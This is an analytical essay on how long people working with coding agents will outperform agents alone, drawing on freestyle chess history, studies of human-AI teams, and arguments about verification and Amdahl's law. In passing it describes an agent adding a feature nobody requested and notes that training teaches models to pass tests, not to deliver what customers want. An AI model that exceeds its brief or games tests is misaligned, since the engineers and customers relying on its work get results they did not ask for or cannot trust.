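# How long software engineering will be done best by people working with AI agents

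## The claim, and what would count as the end of the phase

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a program should do, writing it, checking it and keeping it running. People did all of this themselves for most of the field's history, but in the last few years coding agents have taken over much of the writing. These agents are AI models that plan a change, edit the files, run the program and try again until the task looks done. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times* that the profession was in its "centaur phase". He meant a period in which an engineer working with AI does better than either does alone. The term comes from chess, where a centaur is a person playing with a computer's help.

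Amodei said that software was already in this phase and that demand for engineers might even rise while it lasted, but that "the period may be very brief", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering*, a digest of Business Insider's account. The expected length is less clear than the headlines suggested. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* ties his phrase "low single-digit numbers of years" to the disruption of entry-level white-collar work, which he was contrasting with the much slower move from farms to factories to offices. Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* describes the phase itself as lasting "perhaps only a few years", which is a fair reading of Amodei, though the wording is the reporter's.

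Amodei gave firmer dates in the same weeks, but not for the end of the centaur phase. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January he thought AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which would mean by January 2027 at the latest. In February he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a slightly longer estimate of one or two years for "end-to-end coding" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). The centaur phase cannot end before agents can work from start to finish, but it could continue long afterwards, because an AI that can do the whole job may still do it worse than a good team equipped with the same AI.

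### What a coding agent does

The developer Simon Willison (2026) says the defining feature of a coding agent is that it can execute the code it writes, which earlier tools could not do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how, from 2023, the company's staff copied short snippets from a chatbot into a text editor. Later models edited whole files, and current ones run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents.

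Suppose an online shop's customers complain that their invoices are sometimes one cent off. An engineer gives the agent a description of the complaint and access to a copy of the shop's code. The model first issues a command to search for the places where the program computes totals. Ordinary software around the model runs the command and returns the results as text. The search finds two files, one that rounds the tax on every line of the invoice and another that adds up the lines and rounds the tax once. For three items at €1.12 each and a tax of 20%, the first method gives 66 cents of tax and the second gives 67.

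The agent writes a small test containing that invoice and runs it. The test fails, which reproduces the complaint. The agent changes the first file so that both round once, and the test passes. Then it runs the shop's older tests, and one fails because the refund page relied on the old rounding. The agent edits the refund code and runs everything again. When all the tests pass, it submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes with an explanation, for someone to accept or reject.

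This is close to how researchers test agents. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, uses real bug reports from open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model receives a report and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes a patch. Tests that failed before the fix should now pass, and tests that passed before should still pass. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues, 2026) also lists straightforward bug fixing among the tasks that look more exposed to AI than they did a few years ago.

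The engineer in the shop still had things to decide. Somebody had to judge whether a one-cent error deserved attention that week, and to check with the tax rules or the accountant which rounding was correct. The agent's new test could not show which rounding was correct, because the agent wrote the test to match the rounding it had chosen. Somebody also had to accept the change and take responsibility for it if a thousand invoices turned out to be wrong.

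In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the job as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Agents have compressed the execution layer, but people still choose what to build, verify the result and take responsibility for it. Deciding and delivering both require a deep understanding of the code and the business.

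### Three quantities and two crossings

Asking when the phase ends requires a comparison of three things:

- **H** is how well the best people do a piece of software work without AI.
- **A** is how well agents do it alone, from a stated goal to a delivered result, with no human direction or correction in between.
- **T** is how well the best human-led team does it, that is, one or more people who use agents and keep the decisions about what to build and what to accept.

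The centaur phase lasts as long as T > H and T > A.

The comparison is fair only if everyone starts from the same goal, and it matters how much that goal specifies. Patel suggested to Amodei that an engineer's job includes writing long memos about where things should go. Amodei replied that those memos are part of the company's work, and that software engineering itself includes design documents but not the grand vision. Under this narrow definition, a customer or manager supplies a fairly complete brief, and agents could catch up with the team sooner. If the job includes working out what the customer needs, the agents have to do that too.

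At some point A may pass H, so that agents alone beat the best unaided engineers. This is different from A passing T, but it is often what people mean when they say that AI has overtaken programmers. The "Automated Coder" milestone of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a similar comparison. It is reached when an AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A passing H does not end the phase, because the team can use the same agents, so improvements in A tend to raise T as well.

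The phase ends when A catches T. A should never get far above T, because a team can always leave its agents alone. More likely, the margin shrinks to nothing and people's decisions stop improving the result. T could even dip below A if people slow the work down or overrule agents that were right. The definitions don't determine how much time separates the two crossings. In chess, Amodei's precedent, machines beat the best unaided players some years before they stopped benefiting from a human partner.

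Much of the impressive evidence is therefore about the wrong pair. Uplift, the gain that people get from using AI, compares T with H. A team could work five times faster with agents than without them whether the agents alone were nearly as good as the team or useless. According to Fortune, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said in January that Claude had written all 22 pull requests Cherny shipped one day and all 27 from the day before. Those figures are for T, and to learn anything from them about the end of the phase, one would need to know how those two days would have gone without Cherny.

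### Better at what?

Software work has no single result to compare, unlike a chess game, which has a clock and a winner. It can be compared on quality, time or cost, and A may catch up with T on these at quite different dates.

People will probably become a burden on speed first. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would have taken half the working week. Human attention had become the bottleneck. A team that stops reading its agents' output will go faster, and someone who wants a rough prototype by the evening may already do best to skip the reading.

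The same choice looks worse on quality. AI as Normal Technology cites SWE-chat, a dataset of agent sessions that open-source developers volunteered to log. Changes that users had "vibe-coded", meaning they told the agent what they wanted and did not review the code, introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of code that people wrote without AI. Because the developers volunteered, the ratio may not hold elsewhere. Still, vibe coding is about as close as everyday practice comes to agents working alone, and in these sessions it was fast but produced much less secure code.

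The most useful way to compare is to fix the budget and deadline and ask who delivers the better product. Cost and speed still count, because a cheap, fast agent can use the money and time it saves for more attempts and testing. But a payments company and a hobbyist will set different deadlines, so they may rightly disagree about whether the phase is over.

### A task, a project, a product

The unit of work matters at least as much. Suppose rebuilding the shop's checkout takes 50 changes, and a single mistake left in the code at the end would make the launch fail. Agents get 95% of changes right, and an unaided engineer gets 90% right. If the shop scores each change on the day it arrives, the agents do better than the unaided engineer. An engineer who directs the agents doesn't improve on their 95% that day, so by this measure the centaur phase has already ended.

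Now suppose that engineers, who keep working in the same code and remember what it is for, later find and repair nine in ten of the mistakes, while agents that start every task afresh repair none. If mistakes fall independently, the chances of a clean launch are:

| Who does the work | Right on the day, per change | Right at the end, per change | Clean launch after 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone (H) | 90% | 99% | about 61% |
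| Agents alone (A) | 95% | 95% | about 8% |
| Agents write, engineer repairs (T) | 95% | 99.5% | about 78% |

The agents come last on the project even though they beat the engineer on every task. The numbers are invented, and the result depends entirely on the harsh assumption that agents never repair an earlier mistake. If agents alone also repaired nine in ten, they would reach the same 78%, and A would have caught up with T on the project too.

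Real data show a milder version of this gap between passing a test and being useful to a project. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to judge patches by agents from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. According to The Decoder, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and many of the rejections were for basic functional errors, not just style.

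METR does not take this as proof of a fundamental limit, since the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. If the maintainer supplies that criticism, the improved patch is the work of a human-led team and counts towards T, whereas it counts towards A if another agent supplies it. The agents in the study are also at least a year old, so the size of the gap may be quite different today.

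Tests can also understate a model's ability. OpenAI points out that the tests in such benchmarks were often written to check one particular change, so they can reject a correct solution that uses a different approach. The original bug reports also grew out of long discussions, and a model that sees only the written report may lack something that everyone in the discussion knew.

A product that people maintain for years is even harder to score. The shop's agent might fix the rounding in twelve places instead of one, and every test would pass. The duplication would cause trouble only when the tax rules changed, perhaps long after any experiment had ended. Anyone who claims that agents have overtaken human-led teams should therefore specify the unit. A catching T on bug fixes matters much less than A catching T on products, and it will very likely happen earlier.

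### Performance is not employment

None of this settles how many engineers will have jobs. Amodei told Patel that people had repeatedly misread the forecasts about code as forecasts about jobs, and laid out a spectrum. First AI writes 90% of the lines of code, which Amodei called a very weak criterion, and then it writes all of them. Next it does 90%, and later 100%, of the tasks that engineers do today, including setting up systems and testing features. Even then, Amodei said, engineers would not be out of work, because they could move up to managing. Amodei does expect a 90% fall in demand for engineers, but places it further along the spectrum.

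Jobs can change well before the phase ends. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic had been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions, and that its hiring managers had come to value judgment and autonomy more than technical expertise. AI as Normal Technology cites a study by Federal Reserve economists in which US employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If one engineer with agents can do what ten did before, nine may have to look for other work while T is still well above A.

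Jobs can also outlast the phase. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies can choose to keep people accountable for software through norms, law and policy, even if the technical barriers to automation go away, and that liability law already does much of this. This argument is about employment and could be right even if A had caught up with T. They also make an argument about performance, that whenever AI takes over one kind of decision, the value of human judgment shifts to harder ones. If that holds, T stays above A.

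The two are easy to confuse, because in both cases an engineer still approves pull requests. Suppose the law required a qualified person to sign off every release of the shop's payment code. To find out whether the phase was over there, one would have to check whether that person's rejections and amendments made the shop any better off.

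## Chess as a precedent

Chess is one of the few fields in which people (H), computers (A) and teams of both (T) competed for years in the same open tournaments, so there are results for all three. Amodei put the centaur period in chess at "15 or 20 years". That figure is defensible, but it depends on the start and end dates chosen, and other reasonable choices give as little as three years.

### The machines pass the champions

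In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. A is usually said to have passed H in chess on that date, though the win was narrow and came from a single machine built to play chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls tying two matches against commercial programs as late as 2003, and he thinks people and computers were well matched only between about 1994 and 2004.

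The defeat gave Kasparov the idea of "Advanced Chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game. In León, Spain, in June 1998, he and Veselin Topalov played six such games and drew 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0. In León, the computers handled short-range calculation for both players, which removed one of Kasparov's advantages. But no computer played alone there, so the match could not show whether a player with a computer was better than a computer alone.

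Freestyle tournaments made that comparison possible from 2005. An entrant could be a grandmaster with a laptop, a team with several computers, or an engine (a chess program) running unattended. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first of the series. They had US ratings of 1685 and 1398, well below master level, yet they beat a grandmaster's team 2½–1½ in the final, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Hydra, a purpose-built supercomputer, had already been eliminated. In the main stage, Hydra alone scored 3½ points out of 8, a larger Hydra with human help scored 4, and the amateurs scored 6½, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The larger Hydra was barely tested, and its team had installed it two days before the start.

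Hydra also lost at correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, beat it 2–0 over six months. In *Adams can beat Hydra!*, an interview with Lutzenberger, Nickel guessed that Michael Adams, one of the world's best players, might tie a match with Hydra without computer help. When Adams played it, Hydra won five of the six games and drew the other. So in the summer of 2005, Hydra was far better than a top player alone but worse than a good centaur.

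### When human help stopped adding strength

The centaurs' lead was already in doubt a year later. The engine Rybka won the main stage of the second freestyle tournament with 7½ points out of 8, without intervention from its operator, Vigi Varkey. Each player had only 45 minutes plus five seconds a move. ChessBase's *$16,000 up for grabs in computer-assisted play* (2006) says that engines dominated that event and that the organisers then lengthened the games to take time pressure off the centaurs. A centaur using Hydra still won the final, with a centaur using Rybka second and an unassisted Rybka third (Nickel, *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, 2006).

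The case for 2007 as the end of the phase rests on the sixth tournament. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reports that the engine Rybka, playing alone on 32 processors as Mission Control, came first of 112 in the qualifying stage. About half the field let engines play automatically, and so did five of the ten finalists, as one would expect if human help made no difference. In the final three weeks later, after opponents had had time to prepare, Mission Control finished sixth. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, counts the top four as centaurs, although the human in one of them intervened in only two games. An engine could now finish first in a large field without help, but well-prepared centaurs were probably still a little better.

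*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, written by the computer scientist Ken Regan in 2013, compared the quality of moves instead of results. Regan used a newer engine to grade 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers alone. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the same move as the newer engine. Their average error was slightly larger than the computers', mainly because of one group of engine matches, some of which allowed more thinking time. The error measure seems more reliable, because teams that compare several engines may agree with another engine more often without playing better.

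*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the most direct count, covering the 96 games between centaurs and engines after 18 of the tournament's 29 rounds. The centaurs had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59. They had White, and so moved first, in 54 of the games. Adjusted for that advantage, their score would be about 54% of the points, an edge of some 30 rating points. This small edge could be luck. If each of the 37 decisive games had been a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. One private engine, running on unusually powerful machines, broke even with the centaurs over 30 games.

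At the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle event in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur, a person playing with an engine, came third. One tournament is weak evidence, but the result fits the trend. Engine ratings cannot establish when engines overtook centaurs, because they only allow a comparison between engines and people playing alone. Stockfish, the leading engine, has an estimated rating above 3500, and no person has ever reached 2900. Even that comparison is rough, because engines earn their ratings mostly against each other.

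It has become hard to win at correspondence chess. Draws were already common in freestyle, at 62% in the 2007 final and about 67% in the 2014 event. When Jon Edwards won the correspondence world championship in 2022, one of his opponents entered a wrong move and another withdrew. All the other games were draws, according to a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*. This could mean that people add nothing, or that they add too little to break a sound defence. Another contributor suggests that a better test would be to play Edwards' whole set-up against a novice running an ordinary engine.

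| Event taken as the end | Years since Deep Blue's win (1997) | Years since people could last hold their own (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| An engine alone wins the main stage of a freestyle tournament (2007) | 10 | 3 |
| Centaurs lead engines only narrowly (2014) | 17 | 10 |
| An engine wins and the best centaur comes third (2017) | 20 | 13 |

The mid-2010s look like the best estimate of when human-computer teams stopped outplaying computers alone in games lasting an hour or two. Amodei's figure for how long the teams' advantage lasted is about right if counted from 1997, but 2004 is at least as good a starting point and gives a figure closer to ten years.

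Either way, the table measures the time between the two crossings, from A passing H to A catching T. The centaur phase began earlier, as soon as a computer could improve a strong player's moves. In *Software's Centaur Era*, Marmorstein (2026) argued in May that software had not yet entered its centaur era, because no coding agent could match a first-rate engineer working alone on a long project. The phase can be well under way before agents reach that level, but Marmorstein has a point about timing, since anyone who applies the chess figures to software should start counting when agents alone pass unaided engineers.

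### What the people contributed

One job for people was choosing between engines. In *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton (2005) said they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, divided the analysis between them and compared the evaluations of two programs, Shredder and Fritz. Comparing engines became less useful between 2007 and 2010, when Rybka was much stronger than its rivals, and more useful again once several engines were close in strength. Eventually software took over this job too. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that combines up to ten differently trained systems and switches to another when one gets stuck. It played better than DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero did alone.

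Opening preparation remained valuable for longer. In the 2007 final, an opponent used a fairly new move to steer Mission Control into a sharp line. The engine replied quickly and allowed an attack whose decisive sacrifice lay deeper than it had searched. In 2014, 20 of the centaurs' 24 wins against engines came with White, and Nickel concluded that their advantage almost vanished when they gained nothing from the opening. But people can do this work in advance and store it in an opening book, a file of prepared moves that an engine follows unattended. Mission Control's operator cited a better book as one reason it improved in 2007.

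People were also better at long-range plans. Nickel said that once Hydra had misjudged a quiet position, deeper calculation did not correct the mistake. Better engines gradually narrowed this gap. In one game from 2014, a player who trusted his engines missed a winning queen check. In later tests on the same computer, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to find the check, while Stockfish found the win in three. In the world final, Edwards spent 38 moves forcing an opponent to push a single pawn, in a sequence he thought no computer would find, but the game ended in a draw.

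People also made mistakes that engines did not. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists three games in the Freestyle Battle whose result changed because of a mouse slip or a wrongly entered move. A small number of such accidents can cancel a centaur's advantage when it is only a few percentage points.

### Kasparov's claim about process

Kasparov famously concluded from the amateurs' win in 2005 that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and to a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

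The first half of the claim did not last. Cramton and Stephen never repeated their success. Their team came 54th in the main stage in June 2007 and was 33rd on that summer's freestyle rating list. Varkey, whose Rybka had played without intervention, was first on the list, though his rating was based on only 15 games. ChessBase reported in October 2006 that the pair had tried repeatedly, and that at least one of them had since reached a final under another name, as an engine player.

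The second half has held up better. In June 2007, none of the grandmasters who entered under their own names qualified for the final. A four-person team led by Anson Williams, an engineer with no official chess rating, won in 2014, according to a passage from David Epstein's book *Range* quoted in *Centaurs of vibe coding*. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) gives the team's score as 20½ points from 29 games. Alvin Alcala, who finished one point behind, played alone on rented servers, according to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*.

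Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server before the 2005 event, so "weak human" was a slightly misleading description. He was a modest chess player but a very experienced operator. That experience helped while engines had weaknesses that an operator could learn. As those weaknesses disappeared, even an excellent process had little left to correct.

### Experiments outside chess

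Chess is only one case and might be unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a small but statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations. The combinations did beat people working alone, so AI could improve people's work without there being a centaur phase.

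According to MIT Sloan's summary of the findings, combinations were most likely to succeed where people outperformed the AI to begin with, and in tasks that involved creating content. They did badly where the AI was better and a person made the final decision. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where AI alone was right 73% of the time and human involvement lowered the accuracy.

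Software engineering includes both creation, such as designing and writing a program, and decisions, such as approving a pull request. The results therefore suggest that human approval could start to make outcomes worse while human design still helps. They probably understate how well the best teams could do, because few participants in such experiments had anything like the practice of a freestyle chess player who has played thousands of games with an engine. The experiments also predate today's coding agents.

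### How far the analogy carries

Chess is a better guide to the order in which tasks stop benefiting from human help than to how many years that takes. Human help lost its value first in fast games and last in slow ones, where planning mattered most. Software seems likely to follow a similar pattern, with human help losing its value first in small, urgent, testable jobs.

Several differences between chess and software engineering point to a longer phase. The rules of chess never change and each game has a clear result, so an engine can learn from millions of games against itself. A software project's goals shift, and the problems caused by a bad design may not appear for years, which leaves much less feedback to train on. A chessboard also shows everything relevant to the next move, whereas the reason for an odd rule in a shop's invoicing code may be known only to the accountant.

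Chess also limits how much greater skill can improve a result. Two sound players will usually draw even if one understands the position better, which is partly why the centaurs' advantage stopped showing in the results. Software products have no comparable limit on how good they can be, and a team that hands routine work to agents can attempt something more ambitious.

Other differences suggest that this phase will be shorter in software engineering than in chess. Kasparov recalls that IBM shut down its chess project soon after the 1997 match and that other projects lost their sponsors. But coding agents are a main product of the leading AI companies, which have strong reasons to fix the weaknesses that engineers still compensate for. The agents are also more general than chess engines. Someone had to build a special program to choose between engines, but a coding agent can already review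 another agent's work. And where tests can check work quickly and reliably, agents can practise much as engines did.

Freestyle organisers gave players more time so that people could keep up, but customers are unlikely to be so patient. An edge of 30 rating points can win a tournament, but a company has to pay an engineer's salary for a comparable edge. It may find that more computing power makes up the difference, as the owner of that private engine did in 2014.

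## Arguments for a short phase and for a long one

Chess is no guide to how fast software will change, so people rely on general arguments about how agents improve and what engineers add. Many of these arguments establish only that agents will get better, which also helps engineers who work with them. An argument helps predict when the phase will end only if it gives a reason why agents alone should, or should not, gain on engineers who use the same agents.

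### Why the phase might be short

One argument for a short phase is that training improves models fastest at work a computer can check. Much of software engineering is work of this kind, so agents should catch up with people there sooner than in most professions. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, mostly argues that people will stay necessary, but expects rapid automation wherever a computer can check the result, as with code that has tests.

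Suppose a company gives a model the shop's rounding bug a hundred times, and thirty attempts pass the tests. Training then makes the choices in those thirty attempts more likely and the choices in the other seventy less likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so the company can repeat this with as many bugs as it can collect.

The best reply is that this teaches a model to pass tests, which is not quite what the customer wants. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break an unstated rule for how a program should behave. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an invoice that is one cent off doesn't crash anything. But language models can find some of these bugs, and the simplest method Anthropic tried worked best. Automatic feedback is therefore a good reason to expect A to catch up with T early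 on bug fixes, but a weaker reason to expect the same for whole products.

Another argument for a short phase is that waiting for people takes up a growing part of every job. Agents work in parallel and at all hours, and they keep getting faster, while people do not. If an agent works for four hours and then waits four hours for a review, waiting is half the total time. If a newer agent does the same work in six minutes and the wait stays the same, waiting is about 98%. *Agentic Software* (2026) points out that a change that has to pass through people cannot move faster than those people communicate. Companies therefore have more and more reason to let agents carry on without asking.

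This pressure can push people out of steps they do better, as Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show with an economic model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. Suppose an engineer can write a database query in ten minutes, while checking an agent's query would take fifteen. If the query were the only step, the engineer should write it. But suppose an agent will then build a report page that uses the query, and checking that page takes fifteen minutes whoever wrote the query. Say the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and the engineer has to check again after every failure. Writing the query and checking the page then takes the engineer about 26 minutes on average, while handing over both steps and checking only the page takes about 17. In data on occupations and business processes, Demirer and colleagues also find that AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring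 ones.

In their model, though, a person still checks the end of every chain, so the theory predicts fewer human checks but not necessarily zero. Waiting also matters less when agents have other work to do in the meantime. Running agents around the clock also costs money. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI coding could cost more than an average developer's salary by 2028.

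The most dramatic argument for a short phase is that AI helps build its successors. AI companies use agents to develop new models, and better models make better agents, so progress should accelerate and the phase should end sooner than past trends suggest. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay Liang discusses, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of AI agents doing a decade of research in a year. Liang replies that new research ideas build on one another, so extra agents don't produce them much faster. But Liang concedes that a system that thought 100 times faster than a person could do a year of such work in a few days.

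Faster AI progress shortens the centaur phase only if new models fix the weaknesses that people were making up for, because teams of people and agents get the better models too. New models seem likely to fix ordinary coding mistakes, but less likely to fix a lack of information about what the customer wants.

### Why it might last

Many of the arguments for a long phase came up at a retreat that the software consultancy Thoughtworks held in Engelberg, Switzerland, in June 2026. About 60 invited industry leaders attended, according to *Software Design in the Agentic Age* (Verraes, 2026). The host, the software author Martin Fowler, could attend at most a fifth of the sessions, and wrote that the retreat was not an event that forms conclusions (Fowler, 2026). It therefore produced useful testimony from experienced people, but no measurements.

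The argument from intent is that people discover much of what they want only when they see a result, so a team with someone who can react along the way should do better than agents that have only the original brief. Liang imagines giving an agent $10,000 and asking for an app that earns $100,000 a year. That goal doesn't specify whether the customer would accept an app that was legally doubtful or one that collapsed after six months. Agents can also build too much. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, mentions a team that spent three days trying to find out who had asked for a feature that an agent had added on its own.

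However, a good agent can guess most of what people want. In Liang's simulation, human effort per decision fell from 1.05 units to 0.06 as the share of intentions that the agent could infer rose from zero to 99%. Nearly all of the remaining effort was checking. An agent could also ask its questions before it starts. Liang thinks the argument is most likely to fail if an agent can learn from each answer as it works, though Liang knew of no such agent in March 2026. The argument is also much weaker under Amodei's narrow definition of software engineering, in which someone else supplies the brief.

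A related argument is that agents will make mistakes an insider would catch, because engineers know things about their code and company that nobody has written down, and agents can use only what they can read. Fowler passes on a story about a company that used machine-learning software to decide how often to replace air filters. The software had learned from equipment in the desert, where filters catch dust, but the company's equipment was in the Arctic, where they catch mosquitoes, which rot and can ignite. The damage in the story is $100 billion, so it is best taken as a parable. Fowler also says that people make the same kind of mistake without AI.

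The obvious reply is to write the knowledge down. Verraes found that an agent built much better applications after receiving a description of the business's main concepts and how they relate. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) describes teams that let agents fail, then have the agents review each session and propose changes to their own instructions, while people only prune the result. This should work well for lessons that come up often, but it will work less well for something like the mosquitoes, which nobody thinks to mention until there is a fire.

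Small error rates compound over a long project, so people have to step in at intervals to keep the work on course. Liang calculates that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 36.6% of the time. At 95%, the figure is 0.6%. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80% or higher, a person would have to check the 95% agent every four steps and the 99% agent every 22.

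Liang concludes that people's work will keep growing in proportion to the size of the task. But under the same formula, the need for people can shrink quickly. At 99.9% reliability, the agent can go 223 steps between checks, so a task of 1,000 steps needs four or five checks, compared with about 45 at 99%. Liang also accepts Karpathy's observation that each extra "nine" of reliability takes roughly the same effort, which would mean that each such effort cuts the number of checks tenfold. The calculation also leaves out the mistakes that agents catch on their own by running tests.

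Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a person has to stay in charge because someone must answer for software that harms people, and an agent cannot. This extends the centaur phase only if being accountable makes people check software better than agents would. Participants at the retreat kept raising the need for accountability but did not agree on who should be accountable.

### Verification and machine-checked proofs

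The length of a centaur phase may depend on whether people can check the machine's work. *Nothing to Check*, an essay in the venture capital newsletter Carried Away, compares driving with Go. Drivers can see when to take the wheel, and supervised driving systems are still the norm more than ten years after Tesla introduced Autopilot. In Go, the best players often cannot explain their moves, and there was never a major tournament for human-computer teams. People can read code, so by this argument software should have a long phase. But a computer can usually check anything that people can check by a clear rule, and the rule then helps to train the agents, which could shorten the phase.

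People also have to review what agents produce. Participants in Engelberg observed most often that agents now produce code, tests and specifications far faster than anyone can establish trust in them. Thoughtworks concludes that verification has replaced writing code as the bottleneck. The argument for a long phase is that a company should release only software it has reason to trust, and people supply much of that trust, so they remain necessary even when agents write everything.

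However, manual code review can slow work down without catching many defects. Several practitioners pointed out that nobody in the room could cite data on how many it catches. Some of the checking is also already moving to machines. One team combined ordinary code-checking tools with three models acting as judges, and the share of changes accepted at the first attempt rose from roughly 60% to 80%.

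The most ambitious answer to the bottleneck is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. A small program called a kernel checks every step of the proof. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that language models suit this work because, if they make up an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it and the agent tries again. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes the hoped-for saving, with an engineer reading a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines of code.

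In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that this can work on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the test programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on every input below 64 megabytes, not only on the inputs tried in testing.

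Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the work took a few weeks. By comparison, experts spent years verifying seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proofs are a strong argument against the view that trust always requires a person to read the code, since no reviewer could have ruled out crashes on every possible input.

The proofs still leave much unchecked. They assume that each program runs one sequence of instructions at a time, on a mathematical model of a particular processor design and of Linux. If the model is wrong, the guarantee may not hold on a real machine. The proofs also don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. For example, the shop's invoicing program could be proven never to crash and still charge the wrong tax on every invoice.

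Claude could try to prove the tax correct too, but someone would first have to state the tax rule. If the specification requires rounding once per invoice and the law requires rounding on every line, the proof will succeed but the invoices will be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a formal-verification company, cite an example from mathematics in *The proof is in the spec*. Researchers gave an AI translator the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The translator wrote the step in formal language but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

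People are not reliable at checking specifications either. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agent systems to audit a benchmark for verified code and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. Good specifications are therefore hard to write, and a person's approval is weak evidence that one is correct, but agents can help find the mistakes.

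For now, the best projects divide the work between people and agents. When Google DeepMind verified security properties of the messaging app Signal, people guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents found the proofs on their own. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes 6.5 million lines of proof that nobody needs to read, resting on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that somebody has to trust, a ratio of about 250 to 1.

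This division will suit some software better than others. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can say exactly what an engine should do, but they have no formula for a good seat. If that is right, agents will need people's help for longer with user interfaces than with the libraries underneath.

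### Amdahl's law

Even if people remain necessary for only part of the work, that part limits how much a team can gain from agents. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 30 go on coding and 70 on deciding, discussing, reviewing and releasing. If agents make the coding ten times faster, it takes three hours and the whole project takes 73, so the team is 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 70 hours, and the team would be only 1.43 times as fast.

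This is Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl formulated it in 1967 for computers with many processors, and Liang applies it to human judgment. If people must do a share s of the original work at their old speed, and agents do the rest k times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(s + (1 − s)/k) times as fast. The speedup cannot exceed 1/s, however large k gets.

| Share people must do | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Agents 1,000 times faster |
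|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The practitioners in Engelberg described much the same problem as "two clocks", one for producing code and one for waiting on decisions. Their developers were producing far more, but the time from start to finish had not improved. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a study of more than 100,000 developers in which autonomous agents raised code changes by 180% but releases by only 30%.

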